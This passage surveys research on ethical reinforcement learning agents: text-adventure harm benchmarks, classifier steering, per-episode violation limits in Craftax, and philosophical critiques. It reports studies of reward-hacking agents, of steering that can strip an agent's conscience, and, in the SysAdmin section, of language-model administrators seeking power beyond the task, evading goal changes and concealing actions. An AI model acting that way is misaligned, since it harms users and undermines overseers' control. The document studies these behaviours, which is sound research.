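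The games' writers created any real conflict between earning points and behaving ethically, for example by including scenes that require a violation to progress or unlock an achievement. An agent trained on points will learn to rob a merchant if robbing earns ten points and bargaining earns none, and to bargain if the points are swapped. The experiments therefore show that a reward-trained agent is indifferent to whatever its reward leaves out, as the delivery robot was to injuries. They can't show how often ordinary tasks reward wrongdoing. Adventure stories probably reward it more than most tasks do, because they depend on danger and villains.

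### Steering an agent after training

Mujtaba and colleagues also developed a way to change a trained agent's choices while it plays. They trained a classifier for each type of behaviour on other games in the benchmark, leaving out examples on which human labellers disagreed. The agent's new policy is a mixture:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_RL(a) + α P_C(a).

P_RL comes from the trained agent's Q-values, and P_C gives higher probabilities to actions that the classifier rates as less likely to involve the chosen type of wrongdoing. Suppose P_RL gives robbing the merchant a probability of 0.9 and P_C gives it 0.05. The mixture then gives it 0.475 with α = 0.5 and 0.22 with α = 0.8. Unlike a filter, the mixture makes a violation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

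Each steered agent was meant to avoid one type of behaviour. At α = 1, where the classifier makes every choice, the agent steered away from killing scored 50 for killing, against 102 for the agent with a conscience. However, total violations averaged across the steered agents fell only to 95. One reason may be that killing less often tended to go with deceiving and spying more often, probably because these were milder alternatives in the games.

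The method lowered the agents' scores. At α = 0.5, they averaged 100 for violations and 15.6 per cent of the possible points, compared with 106 and 27.7 per cent for the agent with a conscience. The loss seems to come mainly from disturbing the trained policy, whichever way the classifier steers it, because agents lost just as many points when Mujtaba and colleagues steered them towards wrongdoing instead. At α = 0.2, agents scored 19.2 per cent when steered away from wrongdoing and 19.3 per cent when steered towards it, down from 29.7 per cent.

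A designer can change the target without retraining an agent for every game, but this flexibility also makes the alignment easy to undo. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the agent with a conscience towards killing at α = 0.8, its killing score rose to 163, about the same as that of the agent trained only on points. They present this steering as useful for correcting mistaken alignment, but anyone who controls the classifier and α could also use it to remove an agent's conscience.

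### Errors in moral labels

All these methods depend on a model that can recognise wrongdoing. The model that served as a conscience in Jiminy Cricket answered 63.4 per cent of a difficult set of moral questions correctly. Replacing its judgments with the true annotations reduced immorality from 1.90 to 0.13, so its mistakes caused most of the remaining harm.

The classifiers that Mujtaba and colleagues trained had an average accuracy of 89 per cent, but accuracy is misleading when violations are rare. Killing had roughly 100 positive examples and nearly 20,000 negative ones, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. A better measure is precision, the share of flagged actions that really are violations. It can be calculated from two figures they report, recall and the F1 score:

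precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1).

For killing, this gives 0.203 × 0.942 / (1.884 − 0.203) ≈ 0.11, so about one flagged killing in nine was real. Precision was about 45 per cent for physical harm and 1 per cent for unfairness. Mujtaba and colleagues accept these false alarms because missing a violation is worse. That is sensible for killing, but false alarms can steer an agent away from harmless actions.

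Human labels have problems too. In a check of 42 scenarios from Jiminy Cricket, two annotators always agreed on who was affected and whether the event was good or bad, and they agreed on its severity 95 per cent of the time. Ammanabrolu and colleagues then showed crowd workers 210 annotated events, each with the 15 turns before it. The workers considered 81 per cent of the events morally significant, but agreed with the original label on whether an event was good or bad only 67 per cent of the time, and with the complete label only 24 per cent.

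Context probably explains part of the gap, because the students judged each act without considering what led up to it. The workers also disagreed with one another about good and bad in 17 per cent of comparisons. The students' near-perfect agreement therefore shows that they applied the same rules consistently, but it does not show that other people would accept those rules.

### Newer language models and power-seeking outside games

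*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika et al., 2025) returned to Infocom's games, this time with language models that had no special training for them. Each model could take up to 500 steps, go back to any earlier point and, in half the tests, read the official hint booklets. Progress is the percentage of essential checkpoints reached, and harm is again a sum of severity levels. The longer runs make the harm totals much higher than in 2021, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

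| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Harm without hints | Harm with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 15.9 | 25.6 |

More progress did not always mean more harm. Without hints, Grok 4 and o3 got equally far, but Grok 4 did over 60 per cent more harm. With hints, o3 nearly doubled its progress and did slightly less harm than without them. These models have since been superseded, but unlike the agents of 2021, they got far enough to test the supposed trade-off between making progress and avoiding harm.

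Newer models were probably trained on text about these games, since Infocom's games were popular, solutions have long been available online, and Hendrycks and colleagues published their annotations. Researchers in 2021 and 2022 removed the test games from the data that taught their agents to suggest commands, but they could not do the same for a commercial model's training data. Hints helped the 2025 models a lot, which suggests that the models had not memorised complete solutions, though they may have memorised parts. If a model follows a memorised solution, its harm score partly reflects the choices of whoever wrote the solution. A model that recognises a famous game may also treat the violence as make-believe. Researchers could test for both effects with newly written games.

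The Center for AI Safety uses MACHIAVELLI and the harm score from TextQuests in a risk index for new models. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* reported that Claude Opus 4.5, then new, had the safest average score, 33.6 (lower is safer). The index also covers risks such as overconfidence and vulnerability to jailbreaking, so this average doesn't show how the model behaved in the games.

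*SysAdmin* (Azarm and Wei, 2026) measured power-seeking in a more realistic setting, where language models worked as administrators of a simulated Linux system. It tested for self-preservation, increasing autonomy, acquiring resources, modifying the environment and concealment. MACHIAVELLI counts all power, but *SysAdmin* counted only behaviour that went beyond what the task required. After correcting the automated scores with human labels, Azarm and Wei estimated rates of this behaviour from 0 to about 5 per cent, depending on the model.

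Correcting for a judge's errors matters most when the behaviour is rare. For example, a hypothetical judge flags 8 per cent of runs as power-seeking, catching 90 per cent of real cases and wrongly flagging 5 per cent of innocent runs. The true rate x then satisfies 0.9x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.08, which gives about 3.5 per cent, so most of the flags are false alarms.

When Azarm and Wei told models to seek power, their test detected it every time. This shows that the test can detect power-seeking, but the behaviour might be less obvious in a model that seeks power without being told to. They also found that exploiting loopholes in the task and resisting changes to the model's goals were more pronounced problems than power-seeking.

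## Limits on violations per episode in the survival game Craftax

The harm scores in the text adventure experiments were averages over many runs, and an average can look good even when a few runs go very badly. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, a 2026 preprint under review, Prabhjyot Singh, Majid Ghasemi and Mark Crowley trained agents to limit their violations in every episode. They compared these agents with agents trained by three more common methods and measured how bad each agent's worst episodes were.

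### Cows, trees and distant enemies

Craftax is a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, which Matthews, Beukman and colleagues introduced in *Craftax* (2024). The agent chooses among 43 actions to gather materials, make tools, find food and fight its way down through nine floors. The game generates a new world for every episode. It rewards each of 65 achievements the first time the agent completes it in an episode, for a maximum total reward of 226. Singh and colleagues' agents scored between 30 and 37, so the experiment covers only the early part of the game.

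The researchers wrote three rules, each of which creates a dilemma:

- No Killing: the agent must not kill cows, snails or bats, which are harmless and easy to eat. It can grow plants for food instead.
- Sustainability: the agent may harvest eight units of wood per episode, and each further unit is a violation.
- Proportional Force: the agent must not kill a hostile creature that is more than five squares away.

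An agent trained on the game's reward alone killed a harmless creature in 95 per cent of episodes and took about five units of wood too many. It almost never killed a distant enemy, so the third dilemma could not test any of the methods. The game's design may explain this, because the agent sees no further than five squares to either side and four squares up or down, and can hit a distant creature only with arrows or spells. The rule is also based on distance rather than threat, so shooting back at a distant archer counts as a violation.

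### Average outcomes and single episodes

Suppose a utility function u turns a return R and a number of violations V into one score. A designer can apply it to the averages over many episodes, or apply it to each episode and then take the average:

u( E(R), E(V) ) or E( u(R, V) ).

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a commuter who might want to balance cost and comfort over many journeys or within each one. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues point out in *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) that a patient usually has a treatment only once, and so cares about its result rather than the average result.

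Two hypothetical agents show the difference. Both have a return of 34 in every episode and average one violation per episode. The utility function equals the return if there is at most one violation, and zero otherwise.

| Agent | Violations | Average in worst tenth of episodes | Utility of the averages | Average utility per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 in every episode | 1 | 34 | 34 |
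| Erratic | 0 in nine episodes out of ten, 10 in the other | 10 | 34 | 30.6 |

Only the per-episode calculation favours the steady agent. With a penalty of w per violation, both agents have the same weighted sum, 34 − w, whether the designer applies the penalty before or after averaging.

Judging each episode separately can also favour the erratic agent. If the limit were zero violations, the steady agent would exceed it in every episode and score 0, while the erratic agent would still score 30.6.

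### Four training methods

The first method subtracts a penalty of 10 from the game's reward for every violation. In one version the first violation also ends the episode, in another the fourth does, and in a third violations never end it.

The second method multiplies the penalty by a weight of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 or 10 and trains separate agents for each weight. Like any linear weighting, it can find only policies on the convex hull.

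The third is the Lagrangian method, which Rosen and colleagues also tried on trolley problems. In Craftax, it adjusts the penalty during training to keep the average number of violations per episode within a limit. Singh and colleagues set this limit at 0.5, 1, 2 or 4.

The fourth method uses a utility function that stops crediting the return once an episode has too many violations:

u(R, v) = σ( 12 (k + 0.5 − v) ) R − cv, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

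Here v is the number of violations in the episode, k is the number allowed and c is a small penalty for each one. The function σ is close to 1 while v is within the limit and close to 0 above it. With k = 1, c = 1 and a return of 34, the utility is 34.0 for no violations, 32.9 for one and −1.9 for two. The first violation therefore lowers the utility by about 1 and the second by about 35. A kill raises the return by about 2.5, so the agent still has a reason to commit the one violation it is allowed. A strict version sets k to 0 and c to 10.

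### Why the agent needs a running total

The utility u depends on the whole episode, but the agent learns from a reward at every step. Singh and colleagues therefore set the reward at each step to the change in u since the previous step. Over an episode, these changes add up to the final utility.

Suppose the agent has a return of 20 and is standing next to a cow. Killing the cow lowers u from 20 to about 19 if the agent has not killed anything yet, but from about 19 to −2 if it has already killed once. Because the same action in the same place can lower u by about 1 or about 21, the agent needs a record of what it has already done. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the general problem: the equation behind Q-learning requires returns to add up from step to step, and with a non-linear utility they no longer do.

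Singh and colleagues solve this by adding the return and penalties accumulated so far to the agent's observations. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) had similarly added a safety constraint to the state, aiming to satisfy it with probability one. Singh and colleagues also gave the extra information to some agents trained with a weighted sum, because it might help any agent.

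### Similar averages and different worst episodes

The researchers did 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three runs per setting. They then tested every agent in the same version of the game, without penalties or early endings, for about 2,400 episodes per setting. They counted the creatures that died rather than the game's achievements, which register only the first kill of each type in an episode.

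All four methods reached the same frontier, which consists of the best possible combinations of average return and average violations. Singh and colleagues expected this, because a suitable weighting can reach those combinations. Differences appeared when the researchers compared individual episodes from agents with similar returns on No Killing.

| Agent | Average return | Kills per 1,000 steps | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in worst tenth of episodes |
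|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode utility, one kill allowed | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The per-episode agent kept to its limit almost perfectly but still killed a creature in roughly half of its episodes, because its utility function allowed this.

The comparison with the Lagrangian agent is the fairest, since the two agents had nearly the same return and killed about equally often. The difference is statistically significant but small, about nine episodes in a thousand. The Lagrangian agent was also not trained to stay below two kills in each episode.

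The weighted agent's worst episodes were much worse, but it also killed nearly twice as often on average. The comparison puts this agent at a disadvantage, although Singh and colleagues consider it generous because the agent's return was higher. When agents lie on the same trade-off curve between return and violations, a higher return comes with more violations. A kill is worth 2.5, and a weight of 0.1 makes the penalty for it 1, while the next weight tested, 0.3, makes the penalty 3. Another weighted agent, with a return of 32.9, averaged only 1.18 kills in its worst tenth of episodes.

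The weighted agents that could see their running totals did about as well, averaging 1.12 at a return of 32.5. This suggests that seeing the totals is not enough to produce the per-episode agent's result, although there was little room for improvement at that return.

On Sustainability, the gap was larger. At a return of about 34.5, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations for the per-episode agent and 3.73 for the Lagrangian agent. Singh and colleagues also report that the per-episode agent had more than one violation in 10 per cent of episodes, against 55 per cent for the Lagrangian agent. The per-episode agent's two figures cannot describe the same episodes, because if a tenth of episodes had more than one violation, the worst tenth would average at least 2. The figures may be averages over very different runs, since one training run on this dilemma collapsed. With three runs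 per setting, one failure can distort the result.

### What compliance cost

Agents that almost never killed had returns of about 31 to 32, compared with 37 for the agent trained on the game's reward alone. Strict compliance therefore reduced the return by about 16 per cent, regardless of method. Allowing one kill per episode roughly halved the reduction, to 2.9 points for the per-episode agent and 2.7 for the Lagrangian agent.

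Allowing more kills did not raise the return further. With limits of one, two and four kills, the per-episode agents had returns of 34.2, 34.0 and 33.2, and averaged 1.04, 1.50 and 2.10 kills in their worst tenth of episodes. Singh and colleagues conclude that the incentive is mainly to make the first kill. This fits the game's rules, since a second cow provides food but no new achievement. It also makes No Killing a fairly easy test, because an agent has little reason to go on killing.

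But the agent with a limit of four should have done better. Its penalty was 1 per kill, the same as for the weighted agent with a return of 35.3, which killed three or more creatures in only 1.7 per cent of episodes. The weighted agent's behaviour would have scored higher under the per-episode agent's utility function, so training missed a better policy. Discounting may be partly responsible. The step-by-step changes in utility add up exactly only when the discount factor is 1, and the main experiments used 0.99. Singh and colleagues estimate that this affected returns by up to 3 or 4 points, which is more than the return lost by complying with a one-kill limit.

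### Learning the utility function from examples

The researchers chose the limits and charges by hand. They also tried fitting a utility function to pairs of episodes, using their own rule to pick the better episode in each. This experiment tests whether a network can recover a stated rule, not whether it can learn ethics from people.

On No Killing, agents trained with the fitted function did about as well as those trained with the strict formula. On Proportional Force, no episode in the examples had more than one violation, so the network had no data on worse conduct. For episodes with a return of 40, it assigned a higher utility to three violations (−21.9) than to one (−26.2). The agents lost about 1.5 points of return and were no safer. Learning an ethical utility function from well-behaved agents could lead to the same problem.

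### When a limit per episode is achievable

The study tested only Craftax, and evidence from outside machine ethics suggests that other tasks can be much harder. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested standard constrained agents on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode. On one task, agents trained with constrained policy optimisation averaged a cost of 19, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139.

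Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter methods, including one that added the remaining budget to the state, as in Sauté RL. On the navigation task they studied most closely, the agents' returns collapsed before the worst episodes came within the limit. Several methods succeeded on tasks where simulated robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit. They found that methods tended to succeed on tasks where the agent could often complete an episode safely and with a high return.

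In the No Killing task, an agent that never kills can still earn 84 per cent of the return an unconstrained agent earns. If harmless creatures blocked every route to the game's rewards, a per-episode limit might produce an agent that does almost nothing.

### Whether each episode should count separately

Singh and colleagues argue that averages are the wrong target for ethics because good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another. They accept averages for matters such as power consumption, where using less on one day makes up for using more on the next.

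However, irreversibility is a reason to count a harm, and an average already counts every death. A utilitarian who simply adds up harms would see no difference between an erratic agent that kills ten cows in one episode and a steady agent that kills the same number over ten episodes. Preferring the steady agent requires a further reason. It could be that killing ten cows at once destroys a herd, or that each episode affects a different person, who has a claim not to suffer a disaster for the sake of a good average.

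The effect of a per-episode limit also depends on where episodes begin and end. A Craftax episode normally ends when the agent dies, but a household robot has no natural endpoint. If each day counts as an episode, a limit of one violation per episode permits 365 a year. Mertens and colleagues describe a similar problem for an employer whose staff work with toxic substances. A large dose can injure a worker in a day, smaller doses can add up over a month, and low exposure can cause harm over years. The employer has to prevent all three, but Mertens and colleagues argue that each existing method in multi-objective reinforcement learning handles only one of these timescales.

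## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main experiments in the ten lines of work.

| Case | What counted as ethical | Who supplied it | Where it entered the agent | Environment | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted rewards | A norm against hitting the other agent with rubbish, and praise for using the bin | Researchers | Reward | Public civility game | Fastest route among fully ethical policies |
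| Learned rewards | Patterns in recorded behaviour | Programs standing in for people | Reward | Milk errand and driving tasks | Babies comforted or woken, cats hit, people rescued |
| Vegan Pac-Man | A rule against eating ghosts | Researchers, through a demonstrating program or written logic | Choice between two policies, or a filter on moves | Pac-Man | Ghosts eaten and game score |
| Judging agents | Rules or arguments for four moral values | Researchers, with a user settling dilemmas in one version | Reward | Simulated electricity grid | Judges' scores |
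| Voting | Scores and credences for ethical theories | Researchers | Rule for choosing actions | Four trolley problems | Whether the agent passed the test built into each problem |
| Ranked norms | Norms in strict order | Researchers, drawing on moral psychology | Reward, or a limit on cost | 98 trolley-style grids | Weighted score for following the norms |
| Moral payoffs | Formulas named after moral theories | Researchers | Reward | Repeated two-player games | Cooperation, total payoff and equality |
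| Virtues | Three traits and a goal | Researcher, with agents adjusting the traits | Traits that decide actions | BridgeWorld | Deaths per day |
| Text adventures | Labels for good and bad acts | Students, and a model trained on moral judgments | Values of actions | 25 Infocom games | Harm and progress |
| Limits per episode | Limits on kills, wood and distant attacks | Researchers | Reward | Craftax | Return, and violations in the worst episodes |

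In nine of the ten cases, the researchers set the ethical standard themselves. This includes cases where agents learned from demonstrations, because the researchers also created the programs that gave them. The text adventures come closest to an exception, since the agent's conscience was a model trained on everyday moral judgments. In six cases, the reward reflected the ethical standard.

Success is measured very differently across the cases. For example, there is no known way to compare the number of ghosts Pac-Man eats with the number of deaths per day in BridgeWorld.

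### How the survey classified the literature

Vishwanath and colleagues looked for similar patterns in work published before 4 January 2024. They searched seven databases for "reinforcement learning" together with at least one of eight phrases, such as "machine ethics", "robot ethics" and "value alignment". They narrowed the 605 results to journal articles, conference papers and book chapters relevant to both subjects. The first version of their survey gives the final number as 62 in one place and 48 in another. A revised version reports 808 results and 71 papers. The counts below come from the tables in the first version and include some papers more than once.

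| Question | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Which part of the agent did the researchers change? | Reward 22, policy 8, value function 3, objective 2, other 4 |
| Which kind of reinforcement learning did they use? | Ordinary 14, multi-objective 13, inverse 7, constrained or safe 3, partially observable 2, other 5 |
| Which ethics did they use? | Human or expert values 13, deontology 12, consequentialism 11, virtue ethics 4, unspecified 5 |

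The emphasis on the reward matches the ten cases. Vishwanath and colleagues write that most researchers used multi-objective or inverse reinforcement learning, but these two methods together account for only 19 of the 42 papers they classified by method. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the largest single group.

The counts for ethical theories are the least reliable because Vishwanath and colleagues had to infer the theory used in many of the papers. They found that most papers did not explicitly state their ethics specification, yet they put only five in the "unspecified" group. They classed work as deontological if the researchers wrote down social norms and then trained an agent to maximise a utility function, and as consequentialist if the researchers did not mention rules or norms. They put agents that learned from human values or evaluations in a separate group.

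This makes consequentialism the default label for researchers who wrote little about ethics, and it makes the label depend on wording. Suppose two teams each subtract 6 from the delivery robot's reward for every injury. If one team calls the penalty a norm against harm and the other calls it a cost, their papers fall under different ethical traditions, even though the robots behave identically.

This problem occurs in the survey's tables. Four papers by one team use the public civility game, and Vishwanath and colleagues put two of them under consequentialism and two under deontology. The two vegan Pac-Man agents follow the same rule, but the one that learned from demonstrations is under human values and the one with written rules is under deontology. Differences between the papers may justify some of these choices. But deontology has only one more paper than consequentialism, so moving one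 civility paper from deontology to consequentialism would reverse their order.

The survey is better evidence of a change in method. Early work in machine ethics mostly started from a philosophical theory and turned it into a program. Vishwanath and colleagues found that reinforcement learning researchers seldom follow a specific theory and more often let the agent learn from data or feedback. The number of papers rose steadily from 2020 and was highest in 2023, the last full year they covered.

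### Environments and baselines

Vishwanath and colleagues found only one family of environments in wide use, those in which agents share resources. The usual measure of success is whether the community can support all its members, as in the gathering game with a donation box. The seven papers in this family study problems ranging from simple foraging games to the distribution of water among several communities.

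In a larger group of ten papers, an agent moves through a world where values conflict with goals or with one another. Four of these papers use the civility game and two use vegan Pac-Man, so the size of the group is a poor guide to how many teams share a test.

Vishwanath and colleagues also doubted that some of the environments tested ethics at all. In one, an agent playing Tetris learned where people preferred to put colours. In another, a robot chef learned to cook meals its owner would like. Other agents had to stay out of forbidden areas of a grid, which is a standard problem in safe reinforcement learning whatever the areas represent.

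Most teams compared their agents with agents that had no ethics. This can show that a method has an effect, but not that it works better than a simpler one. When Dubey and colleagues tested a simple majority vote alongside their more elaborate way of combining moral perspectives, the vote did about as well.

Two experiments from 2026 partly address this complaint. Rosen and colleagues provided 98 environments that other teams can use, and three of their five baselines accounted for the moral cost. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* used the same test to compare four ways of training agents to follow the same rules.

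Both experiments mostly compared ways of optimising a standard that the researchers had already written. Neither tested whether voting between theories or learning from demonstrations would represent the same moral problem better. Vishwanath and colleagues had recommended that researchers treat it as established that multi-objective and safe reinforcement learning can produce much ethical behaviour, and concentrate on how to represent ethics as objectives and constraints. The MoralityGym results suggest that optimisation is not fully solved, since one standard constrained method scored below a random policy in most of the reported tests.

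The two experiments also used different worlds and norms. A benchmark makes results comparable only if other teams adopt it, and the Craftax researchers wrote their own rules for an existing game.

*Agent-ValueBench* (2026) instead takes its value systems from established psychological inventories, and psychologists selected and checked tasks in which values conflict. This meets another request from Vishwanath and colleagues, for closer links with moral philosophy and moral psychology. MoralityGym partly meets it too, because its definition of a norm draws on Bello and Malle's psychological work.

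*Agent-ValueBench* describes its benchmark as a way to audit behaviour and disclaims any authority over what is morally desirable. The benchmark might show that one agent favours security and another independence, but not which agent is better. The paper also warns that the same measurements could help someone steer an agent towards harmful values.

### Who decides the ethics

Vishwanath and colleagues found that most papers did not explicitly state who decides what is right or wrong. Where they could identify somebody, they used five groups:

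- The designer, developer or researcher, in four papers.
- A human expert or demonstrator, in three.
- A team of humans and machines, in three.
- The user, in two.
- A person who cooperates with the agent, in two.

Even these groups do not always show who made the ethical decision. The survey lists the Pac-Man agent of Noothigattu and colleagues under experts and demonstrators, but the demonstrator was the researchers' own program, so the researchers themselves had decided what counted as ethical.

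The user's role can be similarly limited. In Chaput and colleagues' method for settling dilemmas, which is in the user group, the user chooses between conflicting values, but the designers chose the four values and how to score actions on each. A resident who thought privacy mattered most could not express this by choosing among the available actions.

Another difficulty with asking users, according to Vishwanath and colleagues, is that too much customisation could make a system tiresome to use. A user who gives up and accepts the default settings in effect hands the decision back to the designer. Vishwanath and colleagues want experts who provide demonstrations to know about competing ethical views. They also recommend checking what an agent has learned when people train it by working with it.

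Vishwanath and colleagues warn against "anecdotal ethics", meaning methods built around the moral sensitivities of their developers. They ask researchers to report their ethical assumptions and biases, since other teams who extend the work may otherwise adopt them unknowingly. The developers' choice of rule hurts nobody in Pac-Man, but it would matter much more for a robot that decides when to override a patient's refusal of care.

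Reporting an assumption doesn't make it acceptable to the people it affects. Ecoffet and Lehman suggested setting credences by survey, which would give those people some influence over the agent, but someone would still have to decide whom to survey, which theories to include and how to turn each theory into numbers.

### When an agent's behaviour counts as moral

In August 2026, Slavkovik, who co-wrote the survey, returned with Aleks Knoks to the problem of unclear standards. They object that researchers often let people train an agent or give it feedback without asking whether the training is appropriate. Such an agent can justify a decision only on the grounds that it maximised its reward. They observe that people may accept "I thought it was the right thing to do" from someone who serves them a vegan lunch, but would expect more from a machine.

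They use metanormative theory to ask when it is correct to call a reward-trained agent's behaviour moral. This branch of philosophy studies what different kinds of standards, including those of morality, self-interest and belief, have in common. Their argument has three main steps.

First, they use "moral" and "ethical" as shorthand for different claims, such as that an action is morally right or that it is morally good.

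Second, they separate morality from other standards. The same action can be legally right, serve a person's own interests and still be morally wrong. A reinforcement learning agent's task reward resembles a standard of self-interest, because it determines what is good or bad for the agent's own goal. A moral standard therefore needs its own reward function, which people can use to judge the agent's actions and policies as morally better or worse.

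Third, they distinguish an overall verdict from the reasons that contribute to it. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, but on the way you see a child drowning. You ought to save the child, but the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, which explains why you should apologise afterwards. If a program gives a reward of 10 for saving the child and −1 for breaking the promise, the total of 9 doesn't show that a promise was broken. Keeping the two rewards separate would preserve both reasons and could help explain the agent's choice.

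One part of this account translates poorly into reinforcement learning. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss whether a response is fitting, or roughly, whether it gets things right. Donating to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying is fitting, but donating to look good is not. Knoks and Slavkovik suggest that a choice in a reinforcement learning system is fitting if it belongs to the best policy. But both donors make the same choice in the same situation, so this test cannot distinguish them.

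#### The test applied to Pac-Man

Noothigattu and colleagues' Pac-Man fails the test because it has no separate moral reward.

An observer could easily supply the missing standard by giving Pac-Man a moral reward of −1 for eating a ghost and 0 for everything else. By this standard, any policy that never eats ghosts is morally best, including one that stands still throughout the game. The constraint policy almost never ate ghosts, so it comes very close to the best. Adding the standard doesn't change the agent or any of its moves.

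The best reply to Knoks and Slavkovik is therefore that the moral standard can lie outside the agent. MoralityGym uses such a standard when it applies its moral metric to an agent trained only on the task reward. Knoks and Slavkovik themselves accept that when researchers have stipulated a set of moral norms, it is natural to call behaviour that complies with them moral. By that test, the Pac-Man agent with written rules also behaves morally, although its supervisor removes moves instead of using a moral reward.

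They could respond that such behaviour may be moral only by accident, which is one of their criticisms of Abel and colleagues' agent. In Pac-Man, for example, the "safe" policy rarely ate ghosts even without a norm, but only because its training had not distinguished scared ghosts from dangerous ones. If its designers had included that distinction, the agent might have learned to eat ghosts for points.

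An outside standard is enough to judge what an agent did, but people also want to know why it did it and whether it would do the same elsewhere. A separate moral reward can help answer these questions, although it doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave in new situations. Knoks and Slavkovik's criterion is therefore more useful as advice for designing agents than as a test of whether their behaviour is moral. They claim only that, other things being equal, an approach is more promising the better it fits these concepts.

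#### The test applied to the civility game

The civility game has a separate ethical reward, so it satisfies the main condition. Its ideal agent also chooses the fastest of the fully ethical policies. This matches the order that Knoks and Slavkovik prefer, in which an agent considers its own goal only when choosing among morally acceptable policies.

But their definition of a right action turns an optional good deed into a duty, because the policy with the highest moral return always uses the bin. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' definition of an ethical policy has the same problem.

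A possible solution is to use the norm penalties in the game's reward to determine whether an action is right or wrong, and the praise to determine how good it is. Throwing the rubbish into an empty space would then be permissible, and using the bin would be better. This fits Knoks and Slavkovik's distinction between rightness and goodness more closely than a single total does.

Their main criticisms of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concern the team's 2026 work on ranked values. One is that a fixed ranking gives each value the same relative importance in every situation. Saving a child matters more than keeping a dinner promise, but in other situations a promise could matter more than somebody's welfare. A designer can soften this by adjusting the rewards, for example by excluding very small risks from the safety reward so that a lower-ranked value decides in those cases. But the designer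 would have to identify such cases in advance.

Knoks and Slavkovik's other criticism concerns "achievement", the value that represents the agent's own task. They think a car that ranks achievement above its passengers' comfort may learn to put self-interest before morality.

A defender could reply that a car has no interests of its own. Its task serves the passengers, and if one of them needs to reach a hospital, arriving quickly matters morally. That is a good reason not to treat every task reward as self-interest. But it also strengthens the objection to fixed rankings, because on a sightseeing trip the same passengers might reasonably prefer a slower, more comfortable ride.

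### Four features of an ethical agent

Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, start from what people would need from an agent in society. They propose that an agent should take account of its user's preferences, adapt as preferences and social values change, follow norms, and take account of other agents.

No method they rate has more than two of these features. In their ratings, MORAL and the electricity agents that ask about dilemmas take only the user into account, and Tennant and colleagues' moral rewards take only other agents into account. The method behind the donation-box experiment takes both norms and other agents into account. The ratings show only whether a method addresses a feature, not how well it works.

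The features can also conflict. In Deschamps and colleagues' example, a passenger in a self-driving car gives weights of 0.1 to speed, 0.5 to saving money and 0.4 to comfort. At a speed bump, braking scores −0.4 for speed, 0.4 for saving money and 2.1 for comfort, while accelerating scores 5, −0.2 and −1. The weighted totals are 1 for braking and 0 for accelerating, so the car brakes.

Now suppose a passenger in a hurry gives speed a weight of 0.6 and the other objectives 0.2 each. Braking scores 0.26 and accelerating scores 2.76, so the car accelerates. It has followed the passenger's preferences, but neither set of weights accounts for pedestrians. A traffic rule would protect pedestrians only if it could override the passenger's preferences.

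Adapting to new values is also difficult because a new value can change the number of rewards an agent learns from. An agent trained on safety and comfort receives two rewards at each step, and adding environmental impact would give it three. Deschamps and colleagues knew of no research on reward vectors that change in length. Chaput's electricity agents could adapt when he added new judges during training, but they always received one reward because the program combined the judges' scores into a single number.

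As in Craftax, researchers may judge an agent differently depending on whether they look at averages or single episodes. Deschamps and colleagues imagine a delivery company that must not neglect either of its two clients, so it scores its truck by the number of deliveries to the client who receives fewer. Suppose the truck makes ten deliveries a day, all to one client picked at random each morning. On average, each client receives five deliveries a day, which gives a score of 5. But on any single day, one client receives nothing, so the average of the daily scores is 0.

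Like Vishwanath and colleagues, they found few environments built mainly to test ethics. Their examples are the gathering game with a donation box and the electricity simulator, which Chaput helped to develop. They suggest adapting existing environments, for example by adding questions that let an agent learn its user's preferences. This would take less work than building new environments and could give teams more shared tests. But an agent that learns its user's preferences may, like the robot chef, learn little about ethics.
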